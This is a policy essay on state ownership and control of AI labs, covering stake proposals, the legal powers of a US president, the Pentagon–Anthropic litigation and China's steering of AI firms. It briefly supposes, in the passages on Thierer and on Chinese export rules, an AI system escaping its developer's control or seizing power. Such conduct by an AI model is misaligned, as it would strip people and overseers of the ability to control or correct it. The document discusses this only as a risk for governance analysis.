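A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In September the company was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would have made the same stake worth about $70 billion. In November it accepted a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which 5 percent would be worth $62.5 billion.

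Divided among about 340 million Americans, $70 billion comes to about $206 each. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value every year would give each person about $10 a year. When OpenAI made the proposal, it was still spending far more cash than it took in, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anything at all.

Sanders's plan would raise far more. Half of OpenAI at its November valuation and half of Anthropic at its opening price on the Nasdaq would together be worth about $1.6 trillion, or nearly $4,800 per American. These figures don't account for the fall in the companies' share prices that the tax would almost certainly cause.

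The two plans differ even more in how much control they give the government. With half the votes and several directors, the government could probably replace a lab's managers, but with 5 percent it would probably be outvoted. If OpenAI's shares came on the same terms as Intel's, officials would usually have to vote with the board. They would also have no special right to know what the lab was training, so they would learn more from a simple reporting rule.

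The government can also earn money from AI through taxes and licences, so it does not need to own shares if income is its main aim. A January 2026 rule, for example, made approval for some chip sales to China depend on Nvidia and other sellers passing part of the proceeds to the Treasury.

A small stake may change the government's behaviour more than the lab's, because officials have a reason to help a company the government partly owns. Lincicome writes that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple to have its chips made in Intel's factories while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption. He also describes two large missile contracts that went to L3Harris three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. The Pentagon needed the rocket motors anyway, so the contracts don't prove favouritism, but state ownership makes it hard to tell.

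Decisions about AI would raise the same suspicion. If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic when it cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic's investors would reasonably have asked whether the order was really about security. Altman's idea of taking 5 percent from every lab would reduce this problem, but it would also give the government a financial interest in the whole industry growing quickly, so officials would have more to lose from slowing it down.

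### What a golden share would add

A golden share could give the government control that a 5 percent stake would not. It might require the government's consent before a lab started a training run above a certain size, released a model or moved its weights abroad. As with a licence for large training runs, officials could block a run, but they could change it only by refusing consent until the lab revised its plans.

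To use the veto over training, officials would have to know that the lab was planning a run and understand what it might produce. A government director could help, as long as managers kept the board well informed. The vetoes over the steel company are simpler in this respect, because closing a steel plant is hard to hide.

A veto can also force a company to continue something it wants to stop. U.S. Steel wanted to end production in Illinois, and the government's refusal kept the plant running. An AI golden share could work the same way if it covered decisions to withdraw a model from government use. A lab that objected to a military use would then need the government's permission to stop supplying the armed forces. The share could make a lab safer or more dangerous, depending on which vetoes the government asked for and why it used them. Under the U.S. Steel version, the president or one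 person he chooses decides how to use the vetoes.

Labs have no obvious reason to offer the government a golden share, but they do need its permission for some transactions. OpenAI's last funding round included investors from the United Arab Emirates, and all the leading labs sell their models abroad. Officials could ask for a golden share in return for approving a foreign investment or an export licence, much as they did when Nippon Steel wanted to buy U.S. Steel.

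Governments may not need a stake in a company to influence who runs it, however. The US government owned no shares in Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, when it helped decide who would run it. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he had left his post. According to Mancini, in *Trump Says He ‘Would Have Loved’ an Nvidia Stake*, Trump said he had been talking to the board "directly and indirectly", and the board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government.

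### How much influence public money could buy

If the government prefers to fund labs, its influence will depend on how badly they need the money. The federal research budget is small compared with the $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts that budget at about $200 billion, which has to cover medicine, defence, space and all other federally funded research.

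These figures are not quite comparable, because capital spending pays for buildings and machines while research budgets also pay for people, but they still show how large the gap is. If Congress moved a tenth of the research budget, or $20 billion, into frontier AI, that would equal about ten days of the four companies' planned spending. The $30 billion the government has committed to all its corporate stakes equals about fifteen days. A lab that can raise private money on this scale can turn down a grant if it dislikes the conditions.

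The government has more to offer where money alone is not enough, because a company that can pay for a data centre can still wait years for a permit or a power line. In October 2025 the administration signed an agreement with Westinghouse and two other companies to begin construction on $80 billion of nuclear reactors by 2030. CSIS reports that the government would help with financing, land and permits, and that AI's demand for electricity was one reason for the agreement.

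The Genesis Mission is the main federal programme for working with AI companies on research. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order directing the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, where scientists could train models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. That December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the size of the programme depends on Congress.

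Genesis fits the free-market prediction well. The government chooses the scientific problems and supplies data and computers, the companies supply models and expertise, and no shares change hands. Officials gain real influence over research on the government's own platform but almost none over what a lab trains in its own data centres, unless the lab comes to depend on federal data or computers that it can't get elsewhere.

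In late 2025, OpenAI lobbied the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder. At the same time, Altman was saying publicly that the market should deal with OpenAI if its bets went wrong. A loan guarantee costs the government nothing as long as the borrower pays. If the borrower stops paying, the government has to cover the debt, and it could then ask for shares in return. A free-market administration could become an owner this way without planning to.

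### The arguments for and against state ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full nationalisation and partial stakes. He argues that nobody can know in advance which AI products and methods will work best, so many companies should be free to try, and that a government that owned parts of them would end up choosing winners. He also thinks that an agency responsible for an industry tends to protect the companies already in it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, had become so protective that Alfred Kahn, the economist Jimmy Carter appointed to deal with it, decided the only solution was to abolish it. A government with influence over an AI lab could also press it to change what its models tell people, a problem that doesn't arise with steel.

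Thierer makes a good case against state ownership of an ordinary industry. He gives much less attention to the possibility that a lab could build something it can't control. Competition exposes bad products because customers leave and the company suffers, but it can't correct a mistake that lets an AI system seize power.

Cato's objections are mainly about money and fairness. Lincicome points out that, apart from Intel, the government's stakes had returned little by August 2026, and several were worth less than it had paid. He thinks even the Intel gain is partly illusory, because the government would have to sell its shares to collect it and private investors would probably sell too. His colleague Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a stake in the teams. The fairness objection is stronger than the financial one, because the Intel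 stake was still worth over $30 billion more than the government had agreed to pay.

These writers have not persuaded Trump, but some people close to him share their views. R Street quotes David Sacks, one of his main AI advisers, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". In August 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a US stake in Nvidia, saying the company did not need financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. That reason would not rule out a stake in a company that did need support.

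Security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders favour nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. They doubt that the labs can make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and free competitors are only a little behind. Under their proposal, the government would turn the research teams into something like national laboratories and run the data centres as public utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

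Their plan could leave the government short of skilled researchers, because it would cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who disliked this go elsewhere. If only one lab failed, its best people could join a competitor, and the government would own a lab without many of the people who made it worth buying. The plan works better if the whole industry collapses, which seemed more plausible in August, when their essay appeared, than after Anthropic's listing in November. They also regard AGI as fanciful and would give the public labs more modest goals, so their plan is not meant as a way to control superintelligence.

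Nick Bostrom, who once expected governments to nationalise a successful project promptly, now argues for making nationalisation harder. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop AGI, that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and that the host government promise not to seize them. Foreign shareholders would have a reason to defend the companies' property rights, and rival countries would share in the profits and perhaps feel less need to race. The host government could still regulate the companies, block dangerous products and even halt development.

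Bostrom also thinks private ownership would be fairer to the world, since an American state project would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, compared with about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

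That comparison is a better guide to who would profit than to who would be in charge, because Bostrom allows for founder shares with 1,000 votes each. As a safeguard, he also suggests spreading a company's data centres over several countries so that no government can easily seize them, but this would also make it harder for any government to shut them down. His plan depends on separating the power to take a company from the power to stop it, which may be difficult here.

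In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Altman said he had long thought it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Futurism reported both remarks. Karp has an interest in persuading other companies to cooperate with the military, because he sells software to it. But his warning suggests that voters and generals might turn against the labs at the same time, which is a possible cause of nationalisation other than bankruptcy or loss of control.

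### Whether failure or alarm is more likely to lead to ownership

The administration's free-market leanings have changed the form of state control more than they have reduced it. They kept the June executive order voluntary and the Intel stake passive. But the administration also dislikes general rules, so it has dealt with companies through individual bargains, in which a chief executive may be seeking a tariff exemption or permission for a merger. A company often has less protection in such a bargain than under a published rule, because it can't point to any limits on what the government may ask for.

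Officials alarmed by a dangerous model have little reason to buy shares in its developer. The order over Fable 5 took effect within hours, and the government paid nothing and took on no responsibility for the company. Buying a majority of Anthropic would take far longer and cost over $1 trillion at its opening price. If officials wanted to control training as well as releases, they could ask for a veto over large training runs without buying the company.

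A company in financial trouble can hardly refuse the government's terms, as the rescues of AIG and General Motors showed. Intel was not close to collapse in 2025, but its stock had been the worst performer in technology in 2024, and it needed the grants that the government converted into shares. Bessent's comment about Nvidia reflects the same reasoning.

There are exceptions. The administration has agreed to put $1 billion into IBM's quantum-computing work, Trump is considering a stake in Nvidia despite its large profits, and OpenAI offered the government shares while investors were still eager to buy them. A small stake in a healthy lab is therefore quite possible, especially if the lab expects political goodwill in return. A majority stake is much harder to imagine unless a lab fails financially, because a healthy lab would cost too much and could resist.

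Such a failure is plausible even at today's prices. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of its value over a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, partly because investors had begun to doubt that AI would be profitable, and regained it in a day. If that doubt returned and lasted, a lab with enormous computing contracts could run out of money. Google, Microsoft or Amazon might buy it before the government had to. The government would be more likely to step in if those companies were also in trouble, or if the armed forces depended on the lab's models.

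A rescue of this kind might come at a fairly safe time, since a lab that can't pay for its computers can't train much. Officials would have some months to learn how the lab worked before progress sped up again. But they would have bought it to prevent its collapse, and would probably want private investors to take it back as soon as possible. For that, the lab would need to grow, which would give officials a reason to approve the next large training run.

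## What US law allows a president to seize or direct

A failing lab would probably have to accept the government's terms, but a healthy one could refuse, and the president would then need legal authority to compel it. Herd thinks existing laws are broad enough to provide that authority. These laws are numerous, but Congress wrote none of them with frontier labs in mind, and each covers only part of what a lab does.

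### The powers already available

The Defense Production Act is the most useful law for a president who wants to direct a company. It lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets to use them. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Pentagon places priority orders routinely, but presidents rarely use the allocation power. In April 2020 emergency officials used it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

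The act does not let the president seize a company. The 1950 version let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A priority order might not cover an unreleased model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. So far presidents have used the act on AI developers only to collect information, under the 2023 reporting rule that The Cairo Review describes.

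Two other laws allow seizure under narrow conditions. A section of the 1948 draft law lets the president order goods for the armed forces, if Congress has authorised their purchase exclusively for military use, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. The other lets the president seize plants that can make arms or necessary military supplies in wartime or when war is imminent. A court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant and whether model weights count as goods. No president is known to have used either law on an AI company.

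Officials have used only one of these powers, export controls, to take a model off the market, in the Fable 5 case. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to technology. The act exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company has few ways to fight one quickly. But export controls don't let officials demand a model's weights, and a team of only Americans could continue training.

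The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. After the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury used the act to freeze the assets of American charities that it accused of financing terrorism. Several labs have foreign investors, so officials might argue that the act covers them too, though a court could doubt that a stake held by an investor in Abu Dhabi, for example, gives the president power over a whole American company. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of foreign property. The Treasury uses the act to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, but no president is known to have used it against an American lab.

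The government has only narrow powers to make a lab keep its research secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. This mainly affects inventions in patent applications, and a lab can avoid it by not applying for a patent. A president can't simply classify a lab's research, because the classification rules cover only information that the government owns, controls or commissions. The main exception is nuclear weapons, since the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret whoever produces it. Labs already do classified work under contract, but no secrecy order covering a frontier model has become public.

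Finally, the government can choose its suppliers. Two procurement laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a supply-chain risk, but neither requires a lab to hand anything over. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

### The steel seizure of 1952

Without a suitable statute, a president might claim that the Constitution alone gives him enough authority. Harry Truman tried this during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court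 ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that this one rested on neither. Two laws allowed seizures at the time, including the Defense Production Act, which then contained a requisition power. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either law, and it called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. A president in a hurry to take over an AI lab would be tempted to make the same argument, which failed in *Youngstown* even though the country was at war.

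Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorised the action, directly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
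3. The action goes against the will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had decided in 1947 not to give presidents a general power of seizure.

A valid priority order to an AI lab would belong in the first group. An order to stop a training run, based only on the president's role as commander-in-chief, would probably belong in the second, since Congress has passed no law on the subject. If Congress debated such a power and voted it down, the order would look more like Truman's, and the president could have less authority than before the bill was proposed.

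### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value, when it takes private property for public use. It doesn't prevent a taking that Congress has authorised. The owner has to give up the property and sue for payment, which can take years.

Model weights are unusual property because the government could copy them and leave the lab with the original. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government's disclosing them can count as a taking. A lab would have a good claim if officials passed its weights to a competitor. The lab would have more trouble showing what it had lost if the Pentagon kept its copy secret and used it only for work the lab had refused to do.

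A regulation can also amount to a taking. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which a railway company challenged the city's refusal to let it build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it interfered with the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. A physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a general rule is. The railway lost, partly because it could still use the station as it always had.

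A lab that had to stop one training run would probably lose a claim for compensation too, since it could still sell its existing models. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) would also weaken its claim. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines. Stopping a lab could therefore cost the government much less than taking it over. A permanent ban on training would give the lab a stronger claim, because it would destroy most of what investors had paid for.

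### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two that had always been in its terms for the Pentagon, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

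Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's abilities and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the act would have treated it as essential.

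Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

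The designation relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The California case concerned section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see how the department used it, change it or switch it off. She also ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

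Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the case concerned section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the judges upheld the designation two to one.

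The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also disagreed with Lin about the facts, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose contract terms it disliked.

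The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about the risk of depending on one supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army can't plan around a system that might refuse an order. But this is a better reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allowed, than to forbid contractors to buy Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

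The Washington ruling gives officials some influence over training. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. A lab that wants defence customers now has a reason to ask which requests the Pentagon wants its models to refuse. It can still reject those preferences if it is willing to lose the business. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, yet investors were eager to buy its shares in November while the Washington designation was still in force.

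On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No later developments had been reported by the start of December.

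### An order to hand over the weights and stop training

Suppose a lab is two months into a training run when its tests suggest that the new model will be able to do most AI research. The president tells the lab to stop the run and to give the Pentagon a copy of the weights within 48 hours, and the lab refuses.

The government would probably use a priority order under the Defense Production Act to obtain a model's weights. The lab would reply that it has never sold the model. Government lawyers could answer that the lab already supplies earlier models to the armed forces, as Anthropic did, and that this one is a newer version of the same product. The lab's argument seems stronger for an unfinished model, which no customer could have ordered, but no court has ruled on the question.

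The halt is harder to justify under the act, because a priority order makes a company produce something, not stop. The president could instead use the allocation power to assign the lab's computing cluster to defence work, which would end the run as a side effect. He could add an export-control order barring foreign staff from the model. If these grounds looked doubtful, his lawyers would also claim constitutional authority, and the case would begin to resemble *Youngstown*.

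A judge would probably ask:

- whether the act covers model weights and computing clusters, and whether the president has made the findings it requires;
- whether Congress has approved such an order, ignored the subject or rejected it;
- whether the evidence shows a real danger, or whether officials are punishing the lab for something it said;
- who would suffer more if the order stayed in force while the case went on.

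Compensation would come later, because a right to payment doesn't usually entitle a company to disobey. The judge's decision about what happens in the months before a final ruling might matter most. Past cases varied a lot.

| Case | First ruling | Main ruling | Who had the advantage in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, counted from the seizure | 22 days: blocked, then restored the same day | 55 days: government lost | Government, which kept the mills |
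| Anthropic in California, counted from the lawsuit | 17 days: government's measures suspended | 171 days: Anthropic mostly won | Anthropic |
| Anthropic in Washington, counted from the lawsuit | 30 days: designation left in force | 200 days: government won, rehearing requested | Government |

A federal judge can also issue a temporary order within hours, and the lab would certainly ask for one before the 48 hours ran out. The order would matter much more for the weights than for the training run, because a handover of the weights would be harder to undo. If the lab eventually won, it could restart the run from its last saved version, having lost some weeks or months. Truman could likewise return the steel mills in roughly the condition in which he took them. But if the Pentagon deleted its copy of the weights, nobody could easily prove that it had kept no others, and officials would still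 know what they had learned from it.

The president would therefore get most of what he wanted by keeping the order in force for even a few days, because he would have a copy of the country's most advanced model and would have paused the run. A 200-day halt would let competitors overtake the lab, so he would soon have to send them the same order or accept that the first one had only changed which lab was ahead.

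### Reserving the computing power

A president could control all the labs at once by controlling the computers they need. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work under the Defense Production Act. The government would start its own AGI project, compel companies to accept contracts for it, and use the Act's allocation power to reserve the necessary computing power. If the project took enough of the largest clusters, nobody else could train a frontier model. This could have much the same effect as nationalising the labs, even though they would keep their shareholders, staff and existing products.

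This route has several advantages for the state. A handful of cloud companies run most of the machines, so officials would deal with few firms, and they could stop a lab's research without understanding it. The gold-mine case suggests that the labs might get no compensation for losing the chance to train, although the cloud companies would expect payment for the capacity the government used.

The plan also has a legal weakness. Before using the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A project that needed a tenth of the country's AI chips could hardly justify taking all of them. If the president's real aim was to stop private training, a court might see the project as a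 pretext, as Lin did with the reasons for Anthropic's designation. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the act, read literally, appears to allow the plan, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

### Researchers can resign

None of these laws lets the president keep a lab's staff at work. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. California, where several of the labs are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Researchers could therefore legally resign. Officials could try to keep them with higher pay or appeals to patriotism, and could prosecute anyone who took secrets with them.

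Some lab employees would probably consider leaving if the government took control. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job and unvested shares, so this is only weak evidence that staff would leave. But losing just a few dozen people could put a government project in trouble if they were the ones who knew how the training system worked.

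Resignations matter a great deal if the president wants to direct a lab's next training run, but less if he only wants to stop one, since a halted cluster needs few researchers. The law is therefore more useful to a president for restricting a lab's work than for making it build something for him.

### Whether the law would bend in an emergency

The existing laws Herd lists vary in how much power they give the government. Export controls have turned out to be as powerful as he suggested. Classification is much weaker, and the Defense Production Act doesn't create the licensing system that, according to one of his chatbots, it could support. His remaining claim is that governments do what they want in a perceived crisis.

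*Youngstown* is the best evidence against a president's power to seize a lab. American soldiers were fighting, and the government insisted that they needed the steel, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Truman, who obeyed. By then he had held the mills for 55 days. That would be long enough to copy a lab's weights, though probably not to learn how to run its research. The case was also easier than one over AI might be, because Congress had provided other ways to delay a strike. If a model had just disabled a power grid and the president could point to no other remedy, fewer justices might be willing to stop him.

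The Anthropic cases also support both sides. During a military conflict, Lin ruled against the president and the defence secretary on a matter they called national security. But she rejected one claim based on *Youngstown* because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to tell his own agencies to stop using a product. The company was better protected against punishment for its speech than against losing the government as a customer. In a published opinion, two judges in Washington read an ordinary word broadly enough to cover normal AI training and deferred to the Pentagon's claim that it had to act urgently, which is the sort of bending Herd expects.

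But the Pentagon used that flexibility to drop Anthropic rather than control it. Hegseth had threatened to make the company supply an unrestricted Claude. He then excluded it instead, but told it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department switched suppliers. Other suppliers were willing to accept his terms, so he had little reason to test the Defense Production Act in court. A president who believed that one lab was about to build superintelligence would have no substitute for it, and would be more likely to risk that test.

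Herd is probably right that the law would not stop a determined president from controlling a lab for the first few weeks. Keeping control for a year or two, while paying the owners and replacing staff who left, would be much harder without Congress, which would have to appropriate the money. Congress could also put the seizure in Jackson's first group by passing a short bill. If the emergency looked serious enough, it might do so quickly, as Herd imagines, and most of the lab's legal arguments would then be about how much the government owed the owners.

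## How China and other governments direct their AI companies

China's leaders face far fewer legal obstacles to taking control of a healthy AI lab than an American president would. The president would have to find a suitable law, defend its use in court and hope that the researchers stayed. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo accepts that Beijing has much more power over private companies than Washington does, but he thinks this gives it less reason to seize one. He calls the Chinese approach "state steering".

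Beijing can steer a lab in many ways. The Communist Party can pass instructions through its own channels. Regulators can review a company's security and data, and decide which models the public may use. State-owned enterprises are important customers. The national plan to 2030 covers government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and dispatching computing power, which could help officials decide who gets scarce machines. Officials also use "administrative guidance", informal advice that a company would be unwise to ignore. Herd's unofficial visit from two officials would be fairly routine in China.

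There is little evidence that Beijing already rations chips, while registration and state investment are much better documented. Trump said in the spring of 2026 that Beijing had mostly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted China to develop its own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. He is not a neutral source on Chinese policy, but if he is right, officials were willing to leave labs short of computing power to help Chinese chipmakers.

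### Registering models

Chinese chatbots have to pass an ideological test before the public can use them. Rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025 also require companies to train chatbots on data filtered for politically sensitive content, according to Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule*. Beijing therefore already has a say over training, unlike Washington. But the rules mainly cover political speech, such as mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre, so a model that follows them could still be very good at breaking into computers. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical future in which Beijing starts testing for hacking ability only after a Chinese lab has released a worrying model.

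On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government added a second kind of registration, for exports. The commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and required companies to register any such exports immediately. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology and what the recipients will use it for. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the export list had come with an interim registration system.

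The AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account affiliated with state television that *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps without registration, because the state is trying to control copies of the technology rather than use of the service.

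Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or source code of its largest models. A model would count if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

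This registration is compulsory, unlike the June scheme in the United States, but it wouldn't stop a lab from training a dangerous model and using it inside China. An export rule can also do little about a system that its own developer can't control, although the commerce ministry said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control".

### Buying a small part of DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion from investors in June 2026, its first outside funding. The government-backed national AI fund had at one point planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That was about 2 percent of the money raised and at most about 0.3 percent of the company. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested around $3 billion himself. Most of the other outside investors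 had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, so he kept control.

Liang also seems to have kept control of the research. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he told investors DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. The state's share may have grown since. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

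Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks outsiders misread such investments as only a government backing a national champion. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, she compares the Chinese state to a digital platform company because it attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. She argues that the fund invests in DeepSeek partly so that DeepSeek's models will run well on Chinese chips, which makes those chips more attractive to everyone else.

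But DeepSeek was already helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers before the fund bought any shares. The state may have needed the stake less than Zhang suggests, because a company that can't freely buy American chips has its own reasons to make Chinese ones work.

### What Beijing could lose by seizing a lab

Triolo argues that Beijing can force a lab to cooperate but not to do good research. The best Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs. A lab taken over by the state could fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power, if its best researchers left or its managers spent their time reporting to officials. War on the Rocks also attributes China's progress as much to market forces as to state direction. It describes brutal price wars between the labs, a form of competition that a state monopoly would end.

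He gives five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
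- Labs escape control over their computing power by using foreign clouds or offshore data centres.

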